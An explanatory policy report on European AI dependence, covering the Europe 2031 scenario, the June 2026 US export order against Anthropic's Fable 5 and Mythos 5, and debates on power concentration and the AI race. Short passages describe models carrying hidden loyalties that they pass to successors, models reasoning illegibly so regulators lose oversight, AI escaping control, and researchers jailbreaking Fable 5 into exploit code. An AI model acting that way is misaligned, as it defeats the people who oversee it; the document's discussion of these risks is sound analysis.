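# European Strategic Leverage in AI: Protection Against Concentrated Power or Acceptance of a Race

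## What Europe is being asked to decide

European governments and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence they neither build nor control. The most capable systems come from a handful of American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with several Chinese developers close behind. Europeans rent access to these systems, which the owners or their governments can restrict or end. In 2026 this dependence became sharply disputed in Brussels and other European capitals. Some people want Europe to build assets that other powers need, so that nobody can dictate to it. Others reply that this takes a dangerous race between the United States and China as given, speeds it up, and may leave Europe more dependent than before.

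### Who owns the models and the machines

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until it gives useful answers. Most leading companies keep the weights on servers they control, so a customer in Lyon sends a task over the internet and gets a result back without ever holding the model. Other developers, notably Chinese ones, publish the weights. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it afterwards, as the technology-policy writer Frederike Kaltheuner points out in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*.

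Europe's best-known developer of large models, the French company Mistral, raises far less money than OpenAI. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. Mistral's latest round as of that June raised €830 million, according to Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues in *Europe 2031*, a scenario whose opening chapters recount real events. In Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy*, Dupont and Pollack-Joyce (2026) think it unlikely that a frontier developer from any country outside the United States or China will win a significant market share.

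Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train AI models and to run the trained models for customers, which is called inference. People in the field often measure compute by the electrical power it draws. In mid-2026 the largest AI supercomputer in the United States stood at 1,250 megawatts and the largest in Europe at 83. Juijn and colleagues put Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5 per cent and America's at 80. Much of the American share belongs to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers commonly reach the leading closed models through these companies' clouds, so, as Kaltheuner explains, demand for the models also raises demand for the clouds.

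Europe does have some leverage further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. This makes EUV lithography a chokepoint, a step that all users must pass through and that few suppliers control.

Customers never hold a copy of a closed model, so its owner can withhold it by refusing their requests. Anthropic did roughly this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company kept it from public release. It gave access to a small group of partners so that they could repair their systems, and at first the group included no European company or government. A government can also order a company to refuse foreign customers, as Washington did within days of the scenario's publication that June. When compute runs short, a company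 may have to turn some customers away even if it would prefer to serve them.

### Leverage, hedges, traps and races

Strategic leverage is the ability to change another actor's decision because that actor would otherwise lose something it needs. A tenant who alone knows how to keep the building's old boiler running has leverage over the landlord, even if the tenant is poor and owns nothing. The landlord will hesitate to evict the tenant in January, but less so in July, when the building needs little heat.

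A hedge costs something now and limits the loss if a feared event happens later. A farmer who drills a second well while the first is still full is hedging against drought. If the drought never comes, the money is gone, but that alone doesn't make the well a bad purchase.

A trap here is a measure that is meant as protection but worsens the danger. For example, a shopkeeper who fears losing the region's only wholesaler might sign a ten-year exclusive contract with it. The shelves stay full, but the shopkeeper can no longer switch suppliers, and the wholesaler knows it. A European measure could likewise deepen dependence, or it could worsen the danger by speeding up a race.

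A race dynamic exists when each developer speeds up or takes less care because it expects the others to do so. For example, when two newspapers chase the same scandal, each editor would rather check the story for another day, but both print tonight because each expects the other to. Appeals to individual responsibility do little to prevent this, because it can happen even when nobody is reckless.

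Leverage is supposed to guard against power concentration, in which a few people, companies or governments can impose decisions on everyone else without effective resistance.

### The Europe 2031 scenario

The proposal that set off the 2026 argument took the form of a story, *Europe 2031*, which seven authors published on 11 June 2026. The journalist Tom Chivers turned their material into prose. Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos work at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank on advanced AI. Judith Dada is a partner in a venture capital fund, Philip Fox works at a Berlin think tank and co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, and Michiel Bakker works at both MIT and Google DeepMind. Stan van Baarsen helped write the Dutch National AI Plan, and Lily Stelling researches AI governance at Oxford. According to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), all of them took part in a personal capacity, the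 Arq Foundation covered expenses such as the website, and no money came from the AI industry. The Dutch edition of August 2026 lists an eighth author, Maximilian Negele. He had already written *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025) with Juijn, Bakker and others, a report on what human-level AI would mean for the continent.

The story was written to explain what people in Silicon Valley see coming and, in its writers' words, to "shake the continent into action". It follows Caroline Dubois, a French trade official at the European Commission, and her friend Christian Vogt, a German who runs an AI company in San Francisco. These two characters are fictional, but everything else up to June 2026 is meant to be factual. The speculation starts in August 2026.

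In 2025 European officials take a cheap and capable Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, as proof that catching up needs little compute. A €200 billion investment plan turns out to be mostly repackaged money. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints, talk of a bubble spreads, just as AI programs begin to write most of the software in Silicon Valley. In 2026 Europe is excluded from Mythos, and then an American executive order gives Washington a say in which "trusted partners" get new frontier models early. The events from this point on are invented. France and Germany respond with a sovereignty programme whose main measure would require critical public services to run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032.

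In 2027 a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, and criminals use it for a wave of ransomware attacks. Public bodies that had already switched to weaker European defences pay the ransoms. The United States and China then both ban the publication of frontier weights, which removes Europe's main alternative to closed American models. In 2028 the United States forces the Netherlands to stop exporting ASML's older machines to China by using the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Europe gets nothing in return. The same year, AI models stop reasoning in language that humans can read, so regulators lose one of their main ways of checking them.

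In Juijn and colleagues' scenario, compute is so scarce by 2029 that Washington rations it by country, putting most of Europe in the middle tier and roughly halving its allocation. The Commission proposes trade retaliation, but too few member states vote for it. In 2030 the leading American AI company buys failing European carmakers to build robots in their plants, unemployment and debt rise, and Chinese state lenders offer southern Europe loans on generous terms. Europe builds data centres throughout this period. According to figures in the margins of the Dutch edition, European compute grows from 1.4 gigawatts in January 2025 to 17.8 in March 2031, while American compute grows from 17.3 to 219.9 and remains about twelve times as large.

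The story ends in March 2031 with an ultimatum. Washington demands a controlling vote over ASML's output and customers, and threatens to cut the whole EU off from American AI if it refuses. Europe has three options:

- It can sign, give up its only bargaining asset and become an American protectorate in all but name, with China threatening to restrict exports that European manufacturers need.
- It can side with Beijing, which might ease the immediate debt crisis but would hand China the decisive technology and bring down an American response that Europe could not absorb.
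- It can refuse both, lose AI access and industrial inputs at the same time, and probably watch the Union break up.

The main story stops before anyone chooses. Europe cannot simply threaten to withhold ASML's machines, because by then the United States has stockpiled enough of them, and built up enough maintenance skill, to go without ASML for longer than Europe can go without AI. In an epilogue set in 2034, Caroline says Europe should have had data centres drawing tens of gigawatts on its soil, so that Washington would have had too much to lose by cutting it off.

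Europe 2031 closes with five recommendations:

1. Invest public and private money in compute and its supply chain (energy, semiconductors, data centres) on a scale without peacetime precedent. Europe should do this partly with American providers, on terms that keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI.
2. Form a small coalition of middle powers, meaning countries that cannot match the United States or China in AI but hold assets they need. The Netherlands, Germany and France would start it, with partners such as the UK, Norway, Canada, Japan and South Korea.
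3. Reform labour markets along Danish lines, so that firms can reorganise around AI more easily while displaced workers get income support and retraining.
4. Build on European strengths in robotics and industrial AI, with screening of foreign takeovers and better access to industrial data for European developers.
5. Offer voters a positive vision of what AI can do for society, which the authors say they have not attempted to write themselves.

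Europe 2031 describes its storyline as "not meant to be a prediction" and asks only that readers find this kind of future plausible enough to take seriously. Scenario writers generally claim no more than that. *Europe's Multiple Futures* (2023), an earlier set of foreign-policy scenarios, says the method is useful for suggesting alternatives and testing policies. Readers have to judge for themselves how likely the story is, and vivid detail makes this harder, because each added event makes the story more convincing but the whole sequence less likely. Kaltheuner also objects that the story shows in detail what happens if Europe ignores a real danger but doesn't address what Europe would lose by acting on a danger that turns out not to exist.

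The authors also see "a serious chance" that advanced AI goes badly wrong through cyber or biological misuse, through extreme concentration of power, or because developers fail to align AI systems with human values and lose control of them. They count human extinction among the worst cases. They deliberately left most of this out of the story because they think a Europe without agency can do nothing about any of it.

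### The two positions

That view is the core of the case for leverage, and it is stronger than an appeal to competitiveness. Even if Europe cared only about safer AI, it would still need American companies to obey the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, and the Act works because those companies want European customers. Juijn told Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction on AI*, that this incentive fades once compute is scarce, because a company that can sell everything it has at home loses little by leaving Europe. On this argument, Europe cannot protect itself or anyone else without leverage, and it cannot wait for certainty before it starts building power plants and data centres, because they take years to complete.

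Opponents start from the same fear, that a few companies and two governments are hurrying towards systems they may not be able to control. They argue that offering those companies land, electricity, quick permits and a continent of customers would fuel the race. Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031: A Response*, objects that the story leaves its assumptions implicit, including that competition is inevitable and that more European data centres will not speed up AI development. Orlowski, in *Running the Wrong Race*, thinks the story adopts Silicon Valley's idea of a single race, which leads almost automatically to more compute and looser rules. Kaltheuner adds that the new capacity would mostly run American models on American clouds, so Europe would spend a great deal on better infrastructure and still depend on American companies.

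These critics do not all want the same thing. Weiler wants effort to go into global governance that could slow AI development. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, wants Europe to compete on useful adoption instead, and doubts that it needs the most powerful models. Someone could accept either objection and reject the other.

The people quoted here also agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. They all think Europe has been slow and is too dependent, and others keep proposing ways to change that. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, urge the EU to rely less on American frontier models as a matter of cyber defence. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a separate group of experts wrote that summer, covers European agency and protection against AI-enabled shocks. Even Orlowski wants Europe to build capabilities that others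 "need, trust, and cannot readily replace", which would give it leverage. The remaining disagreement is about which assets to build, with whom, and how building them would affect the race.

### The judgements to make

A minister or adviser considering such a proposal has to start by asking whose power it is meant to limit and how exposed Europe is to that power today. A data centre near Marseille may help against an American export order but do nothing about a company that has become too powerful. The next question is whether Washington and Beijing could plausibly agree on limits to the race. If they could, helping them reach an agreement might be worth more than any amount of hardware. If they could not, Europe still has to estimate whether its own new capability would add another competitor, strengthen the existing ones, or give it enough influence to be heard when it argues for caution.

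Comparing assets makes sense only after that. ASML's monopoly gives Europe bargaining power if Europe can threaten to use it and withstand the retaliation. Trading data centres for access to American models would require money and electricity and make Europe more dependent, and the promise of access has to hold even when it becomes inconvenient for Washington. A European frontier model would cost far more than a good model some months behind the frontier, which may be enough for many purposes. Once Europe has chosen which assets to use, it must choose partners and decide whether to ask for access alone or also for conditions on how developers test and release their systems. It has to decide all this without knowing how fast AI will advance, so measures that would still be useful if progress is slower are especially valuable, as are signs that would reveal a mistake while it can still be reversed.

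## Which concentration of power is feared, and how exposed Europe is

Supporters and critics of European leverage both say they fear concentrated power, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. One country could use AI to dominate all the others, or a few companies could dominate everyone, including the governments that ought to regulate them. A small group could use AI to seize control of a state, or AI systems could take control themselves. A measure that reduces one of these risks may do nothing about another, or may make it worse.

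### Four ways power could concentrate

In a 2026 article for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, Tom Davidson describes how one country could come to dominate the rest. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything) in American data centres and under American law. The United States could then pull so far ahead that it produces, say, 99 per cent of the world's output. Davidson also thinks China might develop superintelligence first, which would leave Europe no better off.

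A stronger Europe would reduce this danger more than the other three, because the danger is largely that other countries are too weak to refuse. But that strength helps only if neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. If European firms doubled their output by running American models, for example, Europe would be richer but more exposed to Washington.

Domination by companies is a different problem. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, warned in June 2026 that "mega-powerful companies" were entrenching their influence through AI, and questioned what this does to democracy (MLex, 2026). Europe's usual tools against this are competition law and conditions for selling in its market, and a stronger Europe could use both with less fear of retaliation.

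However, some ways of strengthening Europe against Washington would strengthen the companies too. Davidson wants middle powers to host data centres for AI developers, and sees the developers' ability to then bargain harder with the US government as an advantage. This will appeal to people worried about an overbearing White House, but should appeal less to those worried about the companies, because a firm with servers in a dozen countries is harder for any one country to discipline. Kaltheuner also points out that access to a model does not bring control over its price, its terms of service, its safety or whether outsiders can audit it.

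*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to seize a state. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, and it fails if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their work removes this obstacle. A head of government or a chief executive could build a workforce of AI systems that obey one person. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it seems to serve all its users but would help one of them seize power. If that model then helps to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

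Europe could do little to stop this from happening in Washington. A dispute from early 2026 suggests that resistance would have to come from American companies and courts. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defence Secretary then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for foreign adversaries. According to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could not enforce its directive, because the measures looked like punishment.

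Allies could reduce the risk of exclusive access, because if European governments use the same models as the American one, no faction in Washington has them to itself. If a coup there succeeded anyway, its leaders would still face other capable democracies. But Europe would also need safeguards against its own leaders. Kaltheuner objects that the measures in the Europe 2031 proposal, such as state spending on a wartime scale and special economic zones, concentrate executive power and would arguably require governments to bypass democratic procedures. This is far from a coup, but it would move Europe closer to the unchecked government that some people fear most.

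If AI systems escape human control, it hardly matters who owned them or where the servers were. Europe could reduce this danger only by getting developers to slow down, or to test and secure their systems better. It could increase the danger by becoming another competitor rushing to build AI.

### Would strong middle powers be good for the world?

Davidson asks this separately from what Europe or Britain would prefer. He lives in the UK, admits he is biased, and calls his answer a brainstorm, but the list is useful because it includes reasons against his own plan.

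His first reason in favour is that a world dominated by the United States has a single point of failure. If American democracy broke down, nobody else would have the power to keep a free society going. This holds even for someone who trusts American institutions more than European ones, as long as the two would not fail together. If, for illustration, each had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing into tyranny and the collapses were independent, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. The true benefit is smaller because they would not be fully independent, since the same technology and often the same companies would be at work on both sides of the Atlantic. Having two powerful blocs also raises the chance that at least one becomes a tyranny, from 10 per cent to 19 if the collapses are independent. If only one did, the surviving democracy would have a dangerous neighbour.

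Davidson's second reason is that many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one, so empowering them probably means more democracy overall. It might also benefit the United States, because countries that buy AI from abroad want several American companies competing to sell it cheaply, and they want the United States to stay democratic because they expect that to make it a more reliable ally. He adds that several independent societies could try out different ways of living with advanced AI. They would also have to bargain over issues such as who may use the resources of space, and people who bargain in public tend to appeal to principles that others can accept.

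He also suggests that middle powers could press the United States and China to pause or slow reckless development. One might reply that his plan gives middle powers little incentive to do so, since a country whose security depends on getting the newest models has its own reasons not to delay them.

On the other hand, a world with more strong powers is more likely to go to war. Extreme competition can lead them to race to build a dangerous technology or to hand authority to AI systems that do not share human goals. Some technologies, such as biological weapons, are easier to attack with than to defend against, and the more actors can build them, the harder it is to stop every actor. Davidson also worries that his own advocacy could make superintelligence arrive sooner by persuading middle powers to take it seriously.

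Most of the benefits on this list concern domination by one country or a coup in it, while most of the drawbacks concern war, weapons and loss of control over AI. A reader who thinks misaligned AI is by far the most likely catastrophe could therefore accept all of Davidson's reasons in favour and still oppose his plan. The drawbacks also depend on what kind of strength Europe acquires. Davidson wants middle powers to own data centres, factories, robots and parts of the chip supply chain rather than develop frontier models, because he thinks they would struggle to catch up. Owning those assets would add fewer rivals at the frontier than creating a European equivalent of Anthropic.

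### The American order of 12 June 2026

Europe's exposure to domination by one country became much easier to judge in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to two frontier models.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described this as the first known use of US export controls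 against a particular frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). At the end of the month, the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that they could do the same. Mishcon de Reya found this defence somewhat awkward from a company that had advertised its technology as exceptionally dangerous.

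The order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, which implement US export law, let the Commerce Department inform an individual company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its products will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It needs no public notice and can take effect the same day.

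Both provisions fitted the case badly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. A rule about military intelligence in a few named countries is also an odd basis for a ban that covers Canadians and Germans.

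Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat access to Fable 5 as a release of the technology, since users never see its weights or code. The department's best reply would be that access can leak capability through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, and the regulations still do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

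These doubts should not reassure Europeans much. An American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. If it had kept them, European customers would have had to wait for a US court to rule. Even a ruling against the controls might have been temporary, since Congress could still pass the bill. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

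### How Europe reacted, and how access came back

The European Commission's first response was mild. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged the cybersecurity risks that Sunday and said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, insisted that Europe was a trusted partner. According to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), she also urged quick adoption of a package of laws, presented by the Commission nine days before the order, to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology.

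Others were blunter, including the French AI and Digital Council, which in *Dependence Day?* (2026) saw the shutdown as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a nation dependent on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight, and that the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed pooling compute with countries such as Canada and the UK. European researchers in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that this was a wake-up call but disagreed on the response. Some called for massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

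The Commission had to negotiate with the White House for access to a private company's product. Britain, usually Washington's closest ally, had no more success. Downing Street asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

Access came back in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to exempt a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls stayed in place for every organisation not on the list. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports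 that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The Next Web listed ENISA among the organisations that lost access in June, but ENISA had never had access. The Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized", in the words of MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), the news that ENISA had the model came on 10 September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos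 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes part of the wait to months of wrangling over the terms of access. The American order therefore does not explain the whole delay, and Europe would have depended on Anthropic's choices even without the order.

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argues that Europeans overreacted. He sees the order as a hasty response to a reported security hole, made with the only tool the administration had available. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so more cheaply than by shutting down its own most profitable companies. This is a good argument about motive, since a threat aimed at Europe would not have been designed this way. American customers lost Fable 5 for as long as Europeans did, and most users could fall back on Opus 4.8 for the two and a half weeks it was unavailable.

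But Europe could lose access without anyone wanting to hurt it. Mishcon de Reya told British readers that a legal or political dispute inside the United States is enough. The next cut-off could also be easier to sustain. The June order hurt American businesses because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones, so Anthropic and its American customers both had strong reason to get it lifted quickly. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to start identifying which of their users were foreign nationals, in case of future controls. If AI developers learn to do the same, a later order could leave Americans unaffected, which would remove one source of pressure to end it.

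Reiners thinks Washington should guarantee access, but his account of the summer shows why Europeans doubt that it will. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, and received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, had gone to Washington to sign. His first request was for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but he did not receive even an informal promise of it.

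### What Europe has of its own

If access stops again, Europe would have to fall back on what it controls. According to EU institutions cited by Nolan, the Union relies on non-EU countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing, though these figures cover much more than AI. The research group Epoch AI attributes roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI compute to the United States and China together. In its 2025 data on AI supercomputers, the American share was about 75 per cent. Europe 2031 gives the United States 80 per cent and Europe 5, but the two counts may not cover the same machines and do not show a trend.

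Kaltheuner puts Europe's relevant capacity at about 2 gigawatts in 2026. That figure overstates what Europe could use in a dispute with Washington, because American hyperscalers dominate the European market for AI compute, and Europe does not automatically control the chips they own within its jurisdiction.

Investment is just as lopsided. Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, estimated that venture capital investment in AI in 2023 was $8 billion in the EU, $15 billion in China and $68 billion in the United States. More recent deals do not suggest that Europe is catching up. In June 2026, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, about 1/35 the size of OpenAI's March round.

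Europe does better on talent, though it is still well behind. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* covers researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top tier in 2022, 42 per cent worked in the United States, 28 per cent in China and about 12 per cent in continental Europe. The figures are four years old and based on published research. Frontier companies now keep much of their best work secret, so the tracker is probably a better guide to where the talent is than to who knows how to train the newest models.

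The gap between models is smaller than the gap in compute or money would suggest, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated the gap in December 2026 using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Since Kimi leads the open-weight models, Europe's, which include many of Mistral's, must be more than three months behind, though it is harder to say by how much.

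The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Comparisons with models on sale also leave out any that the leading companies hold back, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos, so the lag behind the best existing models is longer than these figures.

### Does it matter to be a few months behind?

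Europe should not sacrifice much to keep access to the newest AI model if one from last summer does nearly everything that a company or ministry needs, because losing access would then be an inconvenience. But if even a short delay leaves a country permanently weaker, almost any sacrifice looks reasonable.

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI and middle powers, argues that short leads compound, though he concedes that they often matter little today. If American engineers discover a better material a few months before European ones, but both need two years to get a product out of the factory, the head start gives the Americans only a small advantage. A head start matters more as AI speeds up the rest of the process. The leader then builds the better product first, learns from how it performs, feeds the results back into its AI and starts on the next version while its rival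 is still on the first. It may also patent discoveries before anyone else can make them.

Leicht also expects the lead to grow from the roughly four months he estimated in mid-2026. AI companies use their best models to build the next ones and spend the revenue on more compute. Followers have relied on studying the leaders' models and distilling from them, which becomes harder once the leaders stop showing their best work. He thinks the difference in power would eventually be so large that European countries could no longer refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases, even if their citizens were richer than today.

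Kaltheuner replies that Europe should pay a high price for the frontier only if several things are true. The newest models must do things that others cannot, instead of doing the same things slightly better. The gap must last, although over the previous two years other models had matched new frontier abilities within months. She cites Epoch AI's estimate that the average lag shrank from as much as one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months by mid-2026. The extra capability must also be worth more to European users than its extra cost, after the American companies have taken their share. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records may get better value from a cheaper model that is nearly as good. She also distrusts the measurements of capability, because developers train their models with the benchmarks in view.

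Raschka's figure for December is about three months, so half a year after Leicht predicted a widening gap, the overall lag had not grown. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because six months is a short test, Raschka and Epoch AI measure the lag in different ways, and neither can see unreleased models. A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in capability if AI research speeds up. A rival three months behind has missed a quarter of an advance that takes a year, but all of it if the same advance takes three months.

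One of Davidson's arguments for access is that AI is worth most in combination with factories, skilled workers, supplier relationships and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies sell similar models and undercut one another, most of the gains should go to the owners of these other assets. This is encouraging for European industry and seems to support paying for access, but it holds only while the models are similar and cheap. Under those conditions, an open-weight model three months behind is also a close substitute, so losing the newest American model would do European firms little harm. Access becomes very valuable only when one or two companies have something nobody else can match, and those companies could then charge Europe most of what access is worth.

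The answer probably differs by use, and Leicht's side has its strongest case in cybersecurity. Network defenders, unlike people using an office assistant, face opponents, and an attacker with a better model can find and exploit a flaw that the defender's own tools have missed. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* makes a similar distinction between the two models that Washington withdrew. The best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Most European companies therefore already had a tolerable substitute for what they lost in June, but ENISA had no substitute for the model it was waiting for.

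More data centres would not necessarily have helped ENISA. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) calls the link between building AI infrastructure and cyber defence weak, and warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to its best models in a crisis. When the paper appeared on 3 June, the organisations with Mythos were 12 named partners (mostly American technology companies and banks), more than 40 unnamed ones, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute had expertise that was useful to Anthropic, and it published an evaluation of the model in April. Developing similar expertise may be a cheaper way for Europe to get early access to cyber models than building power stations, although the British were reportedly left without Mythos 5.1 too.

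For everything else, Europe's fallback in late 2026 is largely Chinese open models. A European company can keep running a downloaded copy of Kimi whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it cannot make Chinese developers publish the next one. If they stopped, the best open models would be American and about six months behind. An American government that wanted to keep foreigners from using frontier models could pressure Amazon as well.

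## Checking whether the AI race is inevitable

Dependence on foreign models is most dangerous if the United States and China keep advancing the frontier as fast as they can. Short leads are then more likely to compound, and a European government loses more by waiting a year to see what happens. Europe 2031 takes this kind of race for granted.

People who call the AI race inevitable are making up to three claims: that states and companies are racing now, that none of them can stop alone, and that they could not stop even together. Someone can accept one and reject the others, and what Europe should do depends on which are true. If the superpowers are not yet racing to superintelligence, the main danger is provoking them into a race. If they are racing but could stop together, Europe could try to help them agree. Europe should treat the race as something it cannot change only if all three claims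 are true.

### Who is racing, and towards what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, published in The Wire China, the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Elsewhere he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

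Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sets out evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on getting AI into industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to exploring paths to general AI. A serious state effort to build AGI would need centralised compute, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise it. Chinese developers also have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

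Some Chinese conduct looks more like racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a road map towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026, Austrian Institute for International Affairs) reports that China's four largest internet companies have committed $84 billion to AI infrastructure by 2027. Forecasters expect Chinese AI data-centre capacity to grow from 10.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 28.9 in 2030. Whatever its government's plans leave out, China is clearly competing, since its best open model is three months behind the American frontier.

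American rhetoric is much more heated, as in President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies have also used the idea of a race to oppose regulation and seek public money. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI and argued that his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race story as a critical asset for American AI firms, because it wins them government patronage and makes the technology's current path look inevitable.

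People who profit from a claim can still be right about it, so American conduct is better evidence than their motives, though it is mixed. The companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and several say openly that they want to build superintelligence. But Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, described victory as a world that runs on American technology. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule all the others would be unlikely to let its rival buy those chips, so Washington looks more like it is competing for customers.

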